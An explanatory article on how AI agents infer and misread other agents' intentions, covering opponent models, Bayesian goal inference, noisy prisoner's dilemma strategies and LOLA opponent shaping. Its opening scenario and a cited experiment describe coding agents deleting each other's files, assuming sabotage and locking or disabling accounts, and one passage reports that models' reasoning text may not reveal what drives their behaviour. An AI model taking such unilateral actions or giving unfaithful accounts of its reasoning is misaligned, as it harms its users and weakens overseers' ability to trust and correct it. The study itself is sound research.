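# How AI agents infer the intentions of other AI agents and misread them

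## What it means for one AI agent to read another's intention

AI agents are programs that choose actions to achieve an objective, often over many steps and without a person approving each one. Some are language-model agents, which are large language models with access to tools and messages. Others are reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and reward. When several agents share a market, a codebase or a game, the result of one agent's action depends on what the others do next. Each agent therefore has to guess what the others are trying to do, mostly from their visible actions.

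Suppose two coding agents share a server, and agent A has been told to rewrite a web service in the programming language Rust. A installs its version and starts on the tests, but ten minutes later the Rust files are gone and the old service is running again. Agent B may have deleted the files by accident with a clean-up script, it may have been told to move the same service to TypeScript instead, or it may want A to fail. The missing files are consistent with all three explanations, but each calls for a different response. A sensible agent would restore the files after an accident, ask the users which language they want if the orders conflict, and might lock B out if it were sabotaging the work. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents were given conflicting orders of this kind and quickly assumed that the others were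 obstructing them on purpose.

Researchers call an agent's representation of another agent an opponent model. The term comes from work on competitive games such as chess, but it also covers partners. In *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), Albrecht and Stone define such a model as a function that takes part of the history of play and returns a prediction about the other agent. One of the earliest, from 1951, is fictitious play, in which each player expects the other to choose actions with the same frequencies as in the past.

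### Intention without a mind

A question about what B intended need not be a question about B's mind. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described an "intentional stance", which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises as treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals because this predicts its behaviour well, with no claim about the system's real nature. The stance justifies talking about intentions but doesn't define them. Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition, and *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) recalls that the researchers who wrote a well-known textbook on multi-agent systems called the attempt "the road to hell".

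*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that an observer can test. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also been guaranteed to produce the outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob would leave the garage alone if he were certain to get the money anyway, so he intended to get the money. He would still light the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, so the car's destruction was a side effect, even though he foresaw it.

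The same test applies to the server case. Suppose B deleted the Rust files to make room for TypeScript. B would have had no reason to delete them if the TypeScript service were sure to run anyway, but would still have deleted them if A's project were sure to fail anyway. So B intended the TypeScript service to run and did not intend A's project to fail. For a saboteur, both results would be reversed. The definition also counts necessary steps towards a goal as intended, so B did intend to remove the files, as a means. A would therefore be right that the deletion was deliberate, but wrong to think its purpose was sabotage.

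This behavioural test depends on how B would behave if circumstances changed, but A usually cannot rerun B under altered conditions and has only one history of B's behaviour to go on. Ward and colleagues also show that the test matches an agent's own reasons only on the assumption that the agent is robustly optimal, meaning roughly that it adapts well to every such change.

For practical purposes, an agent's intention is what it is set to do or bring about. That can mean its next action, its goal, or the rule by which it acts and learns, and an observer can be right about one and wrong about another. If agent B restores the old service five minutes after each of the first three times agent A installs a new one, A can predict when B will do it a fourth time. But A may still be wrong about B's goal, because it assumes malice when B is following an order to use TypeScript. A may also be wrong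 about B's rule, if it doesn't realize that B would stop on finding a note that explains the conflict. Or A may know exactly what B wants and still be surprised when B disables A's account to get it.

*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) measured how much a language model's skill at playing against an opponent can differ from its skill at predicting that opponent. Models played 50-round games of hide-and-seek in which both players chose between two actions each round. The seeker gained a point if the choices matched and lost a point if they didn't. The opponents were programs whose beliefs and action probabilities the researchers could look up. Training on recorded games raised the score of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, from −13.5 to +2.3 points as seeker against one adaptive opponent. A second version, also trained to write down its reading of the opponent, improved its play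 too. Yet its forecasts of the opponent's action probabilities had a mean squared error of 0.131, while always forecasting 50% would have given an error of 0.052. The forecasting test covered only six short games, but it suggests that good play is poor evidence of a good opponent model.

### How agents make the guess

One way to infer an intention is to write down the candidates and update them by Bayes' rule. The probability of a goal, given the actions so far, is proportional to the probability of that goal beforehand multiplied by the probability of those actions if the agent had that goal:

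P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | goal)

Calculating the last term requires an assumption about the agent's competence. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) uses a common one, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(βQ). Q measures how well the action serves the goal, and β measures how reliably the agent picks good actions. The agent acts at random when β = 0 and plans almost perfectly when β is very large.

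Say A thinks a conflicting order five times as likely as sabotage, and thinks B would delete the files with probability 0.8 in either case. The deletion leaves the odds at five to one. So does a second deletion, and a tenth. If B then installs a TypeScript service, which A expects with probability 0.8 from an agent under orders and 0.1 from a saboteur, the odds jump to forty to one. But an agent that had started at five to one in favour of sabotage would still put hostility at 83% after any number of deletions. (Weighing accident against intent takes the same rule plus an estimate of how often actions misfire.)

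An observer can also infer the wrong goal if it credits the other agent with too much foresight, because it will take a mistake for a deliberate choice. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, showed people a maze in which an agent heads for a red gem, uses a key on the first door, and can then no longer reach the gem. People recognised the red gem as the goal as soon as the first door opened. A model that allowed only for random slips instead raised the probability of a yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach without keys. Inferences from a model in which the agent plans just a few steps ahead had a correlation of 0.87 with people's judgements across 16 such scenes.

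Researchers can also train a neural network to predict agents from examples instead of writing the opponent model by hand. In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues built a network called ToMnet that condenses an agent's past episodes into a summary of its character and the current episode into a summary of its present state, then predicts its behaviour from both. ToMnet's predictions about an unfamiliar agent depend on the population it trained on, so they can be wrong about agents from a different population. After training on agents that nearly always repeat one move, it treats a single step to the left as strong evidence of more steps to the left, but its predictions are less confident if it trained on erratic agents.

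Some networks of this sort output an explicit intention. The one in *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) gives a probability to each intention on a fixed list, such as a cook's intention to pick up an onion in the cooking game Overcooked. Other networks model an opponent without identifying an intention. In *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016), He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues gave a network observations of a simulated soccer opponent that switched between attacking and defending from game to game. The network learned only which of its own moves worked best, so whatever model of the opponent it formed included no statement that anyone could check. Against the attacking opponent, it averaged 0.875 points a game, compared with 0.811 for a network that treated the opponent as part of the environment.

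Language-model agents can write out their guesses about another agent's intention. The agent in *Hypothetical Minds* (2024) writes hypotheses about the others' strategies or goals and scores each by how well it predicts their next actions. *Inferring Latent Intentions* (Quan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea in a party game with six players. Five players have the same secret word and the spy has a different one, but nobody knows at the start who the spy is. Each player describes their word in a sentence. Agents running on GPT-4o and other older models won 17% of their games as the spy when they first guessed everyone's role and checked the logic with a theorem prover. That was 78% more often than agents that skipped the guess.

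Newer models still find it harder to infer another agent's beliefs than to act on them. When Xie and colleagues told GPT-5.4 what its opponent actually believed, it chose the best available action in 96.3% of 54 decisions, up from 66.7% without that information. When it had to infer the beliefs from the history of play, its reports of them were less accurate than answering fifty-fifty every time.

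An agent can also skip the inference and assume that the other agent works the way it does. Goodman and Lucas (2020), in *Does it matter how well I know what you're thinking?*, list this "own policy" assumption among the standard kinds of opponent model, and classic game-tree search relies on it. Misreading the cause of another agent's behaviour is an attribution error, and it is called projection when the agent wrongly assumes that the other shares its priorities or reasoning. Goodman and Lucas also measured how a bad opponent model affects performance in a simple war game. A planning method that improves a plan by random mutation did better with no explicit opponent model than with a wrong one, whereas a tree-search method generally did better with a model even when it was inaccurate. The effect of a wrong model therefore depends on how the agent uses it as well as on how wrong it is.

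### Why watching is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that A could not recover B's goal from behaviour alone, even if A could watch B for as long as it liked. They split an agent into a reward function, which describes what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns the reward function into a policy, meaning a choice of action for every situation. Any reward function can be paired with any policy, because there is always a planner that outputs that policy no matter what the reward is. A competent B that wants the Rust files gone therefore behaves exactly like a B that wants to keep them and gets every decision backwards.

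The obvious reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward together, and it does not help. Flip the sign of the reward, and have the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives. The description grows by a few symbols and the behaviour stays the same, so a goal and its opposite come out about equally simple. Worse, some of the simplest explanations are useless ones, such as an agent that wants nothing and just does what it does. (The choice of programming language matters here, and one could rig a language to favour the right answer. The result covers languages in which operations like flipping a sign are short.)

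Inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour requires an assumption from outside the data about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share such assumptions, because they do judge one another's aims and often agree. Their subject was human preferences, but the one-line proof also applies to other agents. The outside assumptions are less reliable for artificial agents. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that an observer of animals can take drives like feeding and fleeing for granted and infer beliefs from actions, whereas with a language model both the goals and the beliefs are in doubt.

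A can still predict B's next action, because the theorem assumes the observer knows B's policy perfectly, and so knows every action. The theorem matters when A has to act on B's goal, for example by proposing a compromise, which works only if it offers B something B wants.

### What a misreading costs, and when it grows

The standard game for studying such losses is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In the table, player A's points come first.

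| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is the action that earns a player the most, given what the other does. If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating; if B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is A's best response either way, and the same holds for B. Mutual defection is therefore the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Both players would earn more, 3 each, if they both cooperated, which makes the game a social dilemma.

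A doesn't need to read B in a single round, but B's rule matters when the game repeats. Suppose B plays tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying A's last move. Over ten rounds, A earns 30 points by always cooperating and 14 by always defecting (5 once, then 1 nine times). Against a B that cooperates unconditionally, always defecting earns 50. These two versions of B look identical as long as both sides cooperate. A can therefore predict B's next move correctly each round while being wrong about B's rule, and the mistake doesn't lower A's score until A acts on it.

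Acting on a mistake also changes the evidence. Suppose A answers each unit of harshness it perceives in B with *a* units of its own, and B answers each unit from A with *b* units. If A perceives one unit that isn't there, it acts *a* units more harshly, B replies with *ab* units, and A then has *ab* units of real harshness to react to. After *n* rounds, the disturbance has size (*ab*)ⁿ. With *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.5, the product is 0.4, and about 6% of the original error is left after three rounds. With *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0.8, the product is 1.2, and the error compounds to about six times its original size after ten rounds. If the product is exactly 1, the error stays the same size, which is why two tit-for-tat players can keep taking turns retaliating indefinitely after a single misread defection.

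Only the product matters, so it can be enough for one agent to respond less strongly. If A halves its response strength to 0.75, the product falls to 0.6 even though B responds as strongly as before. Real agents are less regular, because they change their response strengths as they learn, and some moves, like locking an account, end the exchange.

The loop is hard for A to notice because A's attacks soon provoke B into acting harshly. A then predicts B's next action correctly and may count each retaliation as confirmation that B was hostile all along. Under Bayes' rule, A should consider how likely a peaceful B would be to retaliate in this way after A had just attacked it. If A leaves its own conduct out of the calculation, it will become more confident in its mistaken belief with each retaliation.

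### How researchers know that an agent misread another

To call something a misreading, a researcher needs to know the agent's actual intention. The cleanest way is to set it before play begins, as with the secret words in the spy game, the programmed opponents in hide-and-seek or the conflicting orders in Anthropic's experiment. But the researcher then knows only what the label covers. If a player is labeled the spy, the researcher knows which side it is on but little about what it will do next.

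A researcher can also have each agent record its chosen action privately before the environment carries it out. This is especially useful in games with execution noise, where the chosen action is sometimes randomly replaced by another, because comparing the record with the outcome shows exactly which actions were accidents. Private predictions are weaker evidence. Xie and colleagues had some models write down a forecast of the opponent's move before choosing their own, but they caution that this order does not show that the forecast caused the choice.

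Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and an agent may state there that it takes another for a saboteur. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the case against trusting such text. In one set of tests, researchers slipped a suggested answer into the prompt, and the models often adopted it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Both models are now old, and the paper cites a warning that such tests can overstate the problem. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) notes findings that reasoning text tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. So a long calculation of an opponent's likely moves probably deserves more trust than a one-line justification for an attack.

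Researchers can find causes of a model's behaviour by editing its prompt and running it again. Tools that read a model's internal activity cannot yet replace this method. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave a predictor three such tools, and none improved its forecasts of how the model would react to an edited prompt. One model misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only one of 30. They also found reasoning models whose visible text did not reveal what drove their behaviour. Prompt editing can also be used to study misread intentions. If A writes that it locked B's account because B was sabotaging A, researchers can remove the signs of sabotage from A's record, run A again many times, and count how often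 it still locks the account.

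## Telling an accident from a hostile move in a repeated game

When agent B defects in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, agent A has to decide whether B meant to. Execution noise makes this hard because it can change the move B chose, and A sees only the result. Accidents can also escalate a simulated nuclear crisis, and chance can start a price war between pricing algorithms, but the prisoner's dilemma is simple enough that we can calculate the payoff lost to each misreading.

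In the repeated game, neither player knows when play will end, so each has a reason to protect future cooperation (Axelrod, 2000). The best-known strategy is tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. It won both of the computer tournaments that made the game famous, but in those tournaments every move was carried out as intended.

Suppose two players, A and B, both use tit-for-tat, and noise turns one of A's cooperative moves into a defection. In the next round, B copies the defection while A copies B's earlier cooperation. In the round after that, A defects and B cooperates. The players now take turns defecting and score 5 and 0 alternately, so each averages 2.5 points a round instead of the 3 they earned when both cooperated.

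Only another accident can end the alternation. If the player due to defect cooperates by accident, both players return to cooperation. If the player due to cooperate defects by accident, both players keep defecting, each copying the other.

The long-run average follows from how often each pattern gives way to another. Let ε be the probability that noise flips any one move. Mutual cooperation turns into alternation with a probability of about 2ε a round, because a slip by either player is enough, and so does mutual defection. Alternation turns into mutual cooperation with probability ε and into mutual defection with probability ε. For these flows to balance, the players must spend a quarter of their rounds in mutual cooperation, half in alternation and a quarter in mutual defection:

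¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25

Allowing for two slips in the same round gives the same answer. The noise rate cancels out, so two tit-for-tat players average 2.25 points per round in the long run, whether one move in ten goes wrong or one in ten thousand. Rarer accidents only delay the decline. With 10% noise, the expected score falls to 2.26 by round 20, while with 1% noise it is still 2.38 in round 100.

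Most of this loss comes from the retaliation. With 10% noise, two players that always meant to cooperate would still average 2.89.

### Forgiving versions of tit-for-tat

Generous tit-for-tat forgives some defections at random. If both players forgive 10% of defections, one accident leads to nine retaliations on average, and if both forgive a third, it leads to two. But forgiveness can also encourage cheating. A player that defects once against a cooperator gains 2 points, then loses 3 in the next round if the other player retaliates. Occasional defections therefore gain points on average if the other player forgives more than a third of defections.

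Tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two defections in a row. It ignores isolated accidents, but an opponent can defect every other round without triggering retaliation and average 4 points per round.

If noise makes contrite tit-for-tat defect and the other player retaliates, it accepts the retaliation and keeps cooperating, which stops further retaliation. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that generosity works very well against players that have not adapted to noise, and that contrition restores cooperation even faster among players that have. This is probably because contrition corrects only an agent's own accidental defections. If the other player defects by accident and does not make amends, retaliation continues until one of them forgives.

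### DBS, a strategy that learns the other player's pattern

A fixed rate of forgiveness is the same whoever defects. In *Accident or Intention*, Au and Nau (2006) designed a strategy called Derived Belief Strategy (DBS) that judges a defection by the other player's record. They took the idea from a British officer's story about trench warfare. After a salvo of shells interrupted a quiet spell, a German soldier climbed onto his parapet to apologise and blame the Prussian artillery. Au and Nau argue that the apology was convincing because it fitted the German infantry's past behaviour.

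DBS records how the other player responds to each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. If the player responds to an outcome the same way several times in a row, DBS adopts that response as a rule, such as "cooperates after mutual cooperation". When a move breaks a rule, DBS keeps the rule but starts counting violations. A move that fits the rule resets the count. If the count passes a threshold, which was four in the most successful version, DBS infers that the other player has changed and relearns its behaviour. DBS chooses its own moves by searching ahead for the best reply to the behaviour its current rules predict.

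The threshold has to be fairly high because accidents can happen in consecutive rounds. Au and Nau calculated that in 200 rounds with 10% noise, there is an 84% chance of two accidents in a row at some point and a 16% chance of three in a row.

Those were the conditions of a 2005 competition with 165 programs, in which DBS came third and tit-for-tat 33rd. Each of the two programs that beat DBS had 19 teammates that sacrificed their own scores to raise its score. Against programs outside such teams, DBS and its opponent both cooperated in 54% of rounds, compared with 33% for tit-for-tat. Tit-for-two-tats reached 55%, but it cooperated while its opponent defected in 20% of rounds, compared with 15% for DBS, and it finished 30th. Au and Nau say contrition was of little use here because a program could not tell whether noise had changed its own move.

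*Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017) reports a later tournament of 176 strategies with 5% noise, repeated 50,000 times. DBS came first, with a median score of 2.57 points a round. The runner-up, a small neural network trained under noise by an evolutionary algorithm, scored 2.53. DBS came twelfth without noise, and with its default settings it did not win at 1% noise either.

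A patient cheat can still exploit DBS. Au and Nau describe a "hypocrite" that plays tit-for-tat most of the time and occasionally defects for no reason. Each defection looks exactly like an accident, so only their frequency can reveal the cheat. *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Hutter, 2023) describes a strategy that uses this frequency. It forgives unprovoked defections as long as their total is less than two standard deviations above the number expected from noise alone. With 10% noise, the expected number of defections in reply to 100 cooperative moves is 10, and the strategy tolerates up to 15. After 10,000 cooperative moves, the expected number is 1,000 and the strategy tolerates up to 1,059. The share of rounds in which a cheat can deliberately defect without punishment therefore falls from 5% to 0.6%.

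Hutter combined this forgiving strategy with an adaptive one, which takes over when the best reply to the other player's observed behaviour is expected to score clearly higher. The combination outscored DBS at 1%, 5% and 10% noise in games against a library of 239 strategies. But like DBS, it could not sustain cooperation with a copy of itself. Each copy learns that the other is forgiving and starts to defect, since that is the best reply to a forgiving player. Each then learns that the other defects, and the best reply to that is to keep defecting. Hutter solved the problem with a rule that returns the strategy to forgiving play if its scores have become significantly worse since the adaptive strategy took over. Tournaments hardly test for this weakness, because a program plays nearly all its games against other designs.

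### Inferring the intention behind a noisy move

DBS decides whether to overlook a break in the pattern without calculating how likely it is that the other player meant it. The agent in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (Mahadew and Shock, 2026) does calculate this probability. It models each player's intended move as a hidden state and the actual move as noisy evidence of it. The agent knows the noise rate and learns from experience how the other player's next intention depends on what both players intended in the previous round.

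The agent chooses its moves using active inference, a method from theoretical neuroscience that scores an action on both its expected payoff and what it would reveal. Mahadew and Shock compared it with an agent that uses the same method but treats the executed moves as the state of the game. This action-only agent cannot represent the possibility that B meant to cooperate but defected by accident.

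Let *p* be the probability, before B moves, that B means to cooperate. If B then defects, Bayes' rule gives:

P(B meant to cooperate | B defected) = ε*p* / (ε*p* + (1 − ε)(1 − *p*))

The term ε*p* is the probability that B meant to cooperate and slipped, and the other term is the probability that B meant to defect and succeeded. Suppose the noise rate is 10% and A was 95% sure that B would try to cooperate. The terms are then 0.095 and 0.045, so the probability that B meant to cooperate falls to about 0.68, and an accident is still the better explanation. If A had been only 85% sure, the terms would be 0.085 and 0.135, the probability would fall to about 0.39, and the same defection would more likely be deliberate.

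The two explanations are equally likely when *p* = 1 − ε, which is 0.9 in this example. So if *p* stays the same, more noise makes a defection easier to excuse. An agent with a *p* of 0.88 should blame B at 10% noise and excuse B at 15%. Noise does harm by lowering *p*, because the agent has to learn *p* from a record that includes accidents. If B always meant to cooperate and A set *p* to the share of B's moves that were cooperative, A would arrive at 1 − ε and be undecided after every accidental defection. The agent therefore has to take the accidents out of the record before estimating *p* from it.

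The agent also needs the right noise rate. If *p* is 0.92, an agent that knows the noise rate is 10% estimates a 0.56 chance of an accident. An agent that wrongly believes the rate is 5% estimates a 0.38 chance and retaliates. Mahadew and Shock gave the true rate to their agent but not to the action-only agent, and they acknowledge that the comparison mixes this advantage with the benefit of representing intentions. In practice, an agent could often estimate the rate by comparing its own intended and executed moves, as Hutter suggests, if it can see both and the other player's moves go wrong equally often.

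### When both players infer intentions

Mahadew and Shock paired the agent with tit-for-tat, with a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift, and with a copy of itself. They ran each pairing with 30 random seeds for 5,000 rounds, at noise rates from 0 to 25% in steps of five percentage points.

Inferring intentions helped against tit-for-tat at every noise rate except the highest, where the two agents did equally well. At 10% noise, the intention-inferring agent achieved mutual cooperation in 70% of rounds. Even a player that always meant to cooperate would reach only 74%, since some moves misfire. Without curiosity, the part of the method that values information, neither agent got above 20% against tit-for-tat. The benefit of inferring intentions may be modest, however. In the shorter games that Mahadew and Shock used to choose their settings, the chosen versions of the two agents scored within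 0.05 points a round of each other at every noise rate.

Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its move after a good score and changes it after a bad one. Against a player that always defects, it alternates between cooperating and defecting, so the defector gets 5 points one round and 1 point the next. That averages 3 points, the same as mutual cooperation. Both agents learned to exploit this strategy. The intention-inferring agent was slower to do so because it was more forgiving, and it scored slightly less.

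When two intention-inferring agents played each other, cooperation held up well at low noise but collapsed as noise rose from 10% to 15%. For rounds that follow mutual cooperation, the table compares the *p* the agents had learned by round 500 with the break-even value.

| Noise rate | Break-even *p* | Learned *p* | Learned *p*, to the fifth power | Rounds of mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
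| 5% | 0.95 | 0.954 | 0.79 | 80% |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.907 | 0.61 | 60% |
| 15% | 0.85 | 0.761 | 0.26 | 25% |

Even where cooperation survived, the agents were barely willing to forgive a single defection. Cooperation between two agents that considered only actions declined gradually, and at noise levels of 15% and above they outscored the agents that inferred intentions. In a stag hunt, where nobody gains by defecting against a cooperator, cooperation did not suddenly collapse, and inferring intentions made little difference.

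### Whether the agents misread each other

Mahadew and Shock argue that the agents' inferences stay accurate and that cooperation collapses because of what they correctly infer. Each agent plans five rounds ahead, so it needs the other player's cooperative intention to last that long. If the intention has a chance *p* of lasting through each round, its chance of lasting through all five is *p*⁵, which falls below one half between 10% and 15% noise. The ability to recognise accidents hardly changes. At all three noise rates in the table, the best rule is to forgive up to two defections in five rounds. Even at 15% noise, this rule would misjudge a player that meant to cooperate in all five rounds, or one that meant to defect in all five, less than 3% of the time. On this account, retaliation is rational because lasting cooperation has become unlikely.

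That test leaves out players that mix cooperation and defection, which are the hardest to judge. At 15% noise, a player that meant to defect in just one of the five rounds would show two defections or fewer about 90% of the time, so the rule would usually classify it as a full cooperator. Mahadew and Shock consider such mixed behaviour but argue that it is temporary, because play tends to settle into steady cooperation or steady defection.

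The account also explains how a collapse continues better than how it begins. By Mahadew and Shock's own analysis, two agents that both mean to cooperate stop cooperating only when one makes an attribution error, mistaking an accident for a deliberate defection. That agent then defects on purpose, and the other correctly recognises this as deliberate and retaliates. From then on, both can be right about each other's intentions in every round.

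The agents can still be wrong about each other's rules. The learning method assumes that the other player follows a fixed rule, which is true of tit-for-tat but false of another learner. Mahadew and Shock admit this and say the error compounds as the two agents adapt to each other. Suppose A retaliates after an accident and B retaliates in turn. A is right that B meant to defect, but B might have kept cooperating if A had let the accident pass, and A's model doesn't account for B's changing beliefs about A. A counts B's retaliation as evidence of how B behaves, which lowers *p* and makes A quicker to blame B next time. Cooperation may already have broken down by round 500 in the games that produced the low *p* at 15% noise, so the breakdown may have partly caused that low value.

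Mahadew and Shock's test of different starting beliefs suggests that cooperation can survive 15% noise. In their main experiment, agents began with no particular expectation about how the other player would respond, and mutual cooperation occurred in 26% of rounds at that noise level. When agents started out expecting reciprocity, it rose to 71%, in games of the same length and with the same noise. Two players that always meant to cooperate would reach only 72%, because each player's move has an 85% chance of coming out as intended, so these agents almost never defected on purpose. Agents that started out expecting defection cooperated in 14% of rounds.

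Updating beliefs less often also helped the agents keep cooperating with each other despite noise. They judge the other player's current intention every round, but update their model of its behaviour only at set intervals. With 10% noise and five-round planning, agents that updated the model every five rounds cooperated with each other in 17% of rounds, while agents that updated it every 50 rounds did so in 74%. Frequent updates let a short run of accidents change *p* before enough evidence has come in to correct it. The action-only agents improved by about as much, from 4% to 58%, so at this noise rate the update interval mattered more than whether the agents inferred intentions. Without noise, the longer interval reduced cooperation slightly, from 98% to 92%. Against tit-for-tat at 10% noise, it reduced cooperation from 65% to 52%.

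These figures on updating come from the search for good settings, which found more cooperation than the main experiment did. With identical settings and 15% noise, the intention-inferring agents cooperated in 37% of rounds in the search and 25% in the main experiment. The search used five games of 1,000 rounds for each setting, and the main experiment used 30 games of 5,000. A longer game gives cooperation more time to collapse and includes more rounds after the collapse, which would also explain why cooperation at 10% noise was 74% in the search and 60% in the main experiment. But chance could account for some of the gap. Near the threshold, cooperation tends to either last the whole game or collapse, and with only five games, one in which it lasts instead of collapsing can raise the average by 14 percentage points.

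Mahadew and Shock call the collapse a property of mutual inference, but another kind of agent avoids it at higher error rates. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that infers what the other player values. The other player may care only about its own payoff, may care equally about everyone's, or may be a reciprocator like the agent itself, which cares about others to the extent that it believes they are reciprocators too. The agent also models the other player's inferences about it, so it can recognise that a player who withheld cooperation may have been responding to something the agent did and is not necessarily selfish. In simulations where successful strategies spread through a population, simpler strategies such as generous tit-for-tat no longer sustained cooperation once more than 10% of actions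 went wrong. The reciprocators still outcompeted them at two to three times that error rate.

The reciprocators had an easier task in some ways. Their list of candidate types included every player's true type, they began with a 50% belief that a stranger was also a reciprocator, and they had much less temptation to defect because they cared about each other's payoffs. They also assumed that everyone involved had seen the same events. In simulations where players met only once and judged each other by watching, cooperation survived error rates of over 20% in carrying out actions, but an error rate of 7.5% in what players saw was enough for selfish players to take over.

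## Learning agents that assume the other will adapt to them

Two learning agents can stop cooperating in a noisy prisoner's dilemma when each models the other as following a fixed rule. An agent can instead expect the other to learn and try to influence what it learns. But it can still be wrong about how the other learns, and this error can leave both worse off than if neither had tried to anticipate the other's learning.

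### Why a learning opponent is a moving target

Many reinforcement-learning agents learn through small changes to their parameters, the adjustable numbers their behaviour depends on. Training estimates how a small change in each parameter would affect the agent's return, the total reward it can expect. These estimates form the gradient, and the agent adjusts its parameters slightly in the direction that raises its return.

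In a game, an agent's gradient depends on the other agent's parameters as well as its own. A naive learner calculates its gradient as if the other agent's parameters were fixed, but they change with every step if the other agent is learning too. Davies, Tian and Wang (2020), in *Learning to Model Opponent Learning (Student Abstract)*, call the assumption of a fixed opponent unrealistic because agents have an incentive to keep adapting.

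The error can compound, as in a game where one player controls *x* and wants the product *xy* to be low, while the other controls *y* and wants it to be high. The only equilibrium is *x* = *y* = 0. Each naive step would help the player that takes it if the other stood still, but together the steps make the players spiral away from the equilibrium. With a step size of 0.1, they are 64% further from it after 100 steps than where they started.

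In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, naive learners usually end up defecting. If A and B both start by choosing at random, neither reacts to the other's moves, so each gains by defecting more often. Neither agent's gradient includes the effect of its own defections on what the other learns.

### How LOLA looks one step ahead

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, a method in which an agent accounts for how its own policy affects what the other agent learns. The paper started a line of research on opponent shaping, in which agents try to influence how others learn.

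A LOLA agent A first calculates the step that B would take as a naive learner. It then works out what its own return would be after that step, and changes its parameters to raise this future return. In doing so, A allows for the fact that B's step depends on A's parameters. If V is an agent's return, ∇ is a gradient with respect to the parameters of the agent named beside it, and δ and η are the step sizes of A and B, the change in A's parameters is:

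δ ∇_A V_A + δη (∇_B V_A)ᵀ ∇_A∇_B V_B

The first term is the naive learner's update. The second multiplies how much A would benefit from a change in B's parameters by how a change in A's parameters would alter B's next step. OpenAI's *Learning to model other minds* describes this product as a measure of how A can change B's learning to A's advantage. For example, if A starts to cooperate only when B has cooperated, B's gradient shifts towards cooperation, which helps A in a way that a naive learner doesn't take into account.

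Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a prisoner's dilemma where each player loses 1 point a round if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. After training, pairs of naive learners lost an average of 1.98 points a round and played tit-for-tat 21% of the time. Pairs of LOLA agents lost an average of 1.06 and played tit-for-tat 81% of the time. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the researchers were surprised to see tit-for-tat emerge.

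When two LOLA agents play each other, each wrongly assumes that the other is a naive learner. In a test by Foerster and colleagues, this mistake did no harm, and correcting it made the results slightly worse. They built a second-order agent, which assumes that its opponent uses LOLA. It lost 1.17 points a round against a LOLA agent, while an ordinary LOLA agent lost 1.04 against the same opponent.

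### Two riders who each expect the other to give way

In other games the mistake hurts both agents. Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018), in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, imagined two riders facing opposite ways on a tandem, pedalling with forces *x* and *y*. The bicycle moves smoothly only if the forces are roughly opposite, so that *x* + *y* is near zero, but each rider finds it easier to pedal forwards. Their losses, which they try to minimise, are:

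L₁ = (*x* + *y*)² − 2*x*

L₂ = (*x* + *y*)² − 2*y*

If *s* stands for *x* + *y*, the total loss is 2*s*² − 2*s*. A naive rider stops adjusting its force when the slope of its own loss, 2*s* − 2, reaches zero. Naive riders therefore settle at *s* = 1, where the total loss is 0. (They could get it down to −0.5 by both pedalling less hard, but neither gains by easing off alone.)

Now suppose each rider uses LOLA and expects the other to take a naive step of size 0.1. Rider 1 expects *y* to change by −0.1 × (2*s* − 2), which would bring the sum to 0.8*s* + 0.2. It therefore minimises (0.8*s* + 0.2)² − 2*x*. The slope with respect to *x* is zero when 1.6 × (0.8*s* + 0.2) = 2, which gives *s* = 1.3125. Rider 2 reaches the same result, and the total loss is about 0.82.

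Each rider pushes too hard because it expects the other to back off by 0.2 units for every extra unit of force. Once they settle, each still expects the other to back off by 0.0625 units on the next step. Neither does, but both repeat the prediction at every step because LOLA never checks its predictions against what the other agent did. Letcher and colleagues call this behaviour "arrogant".

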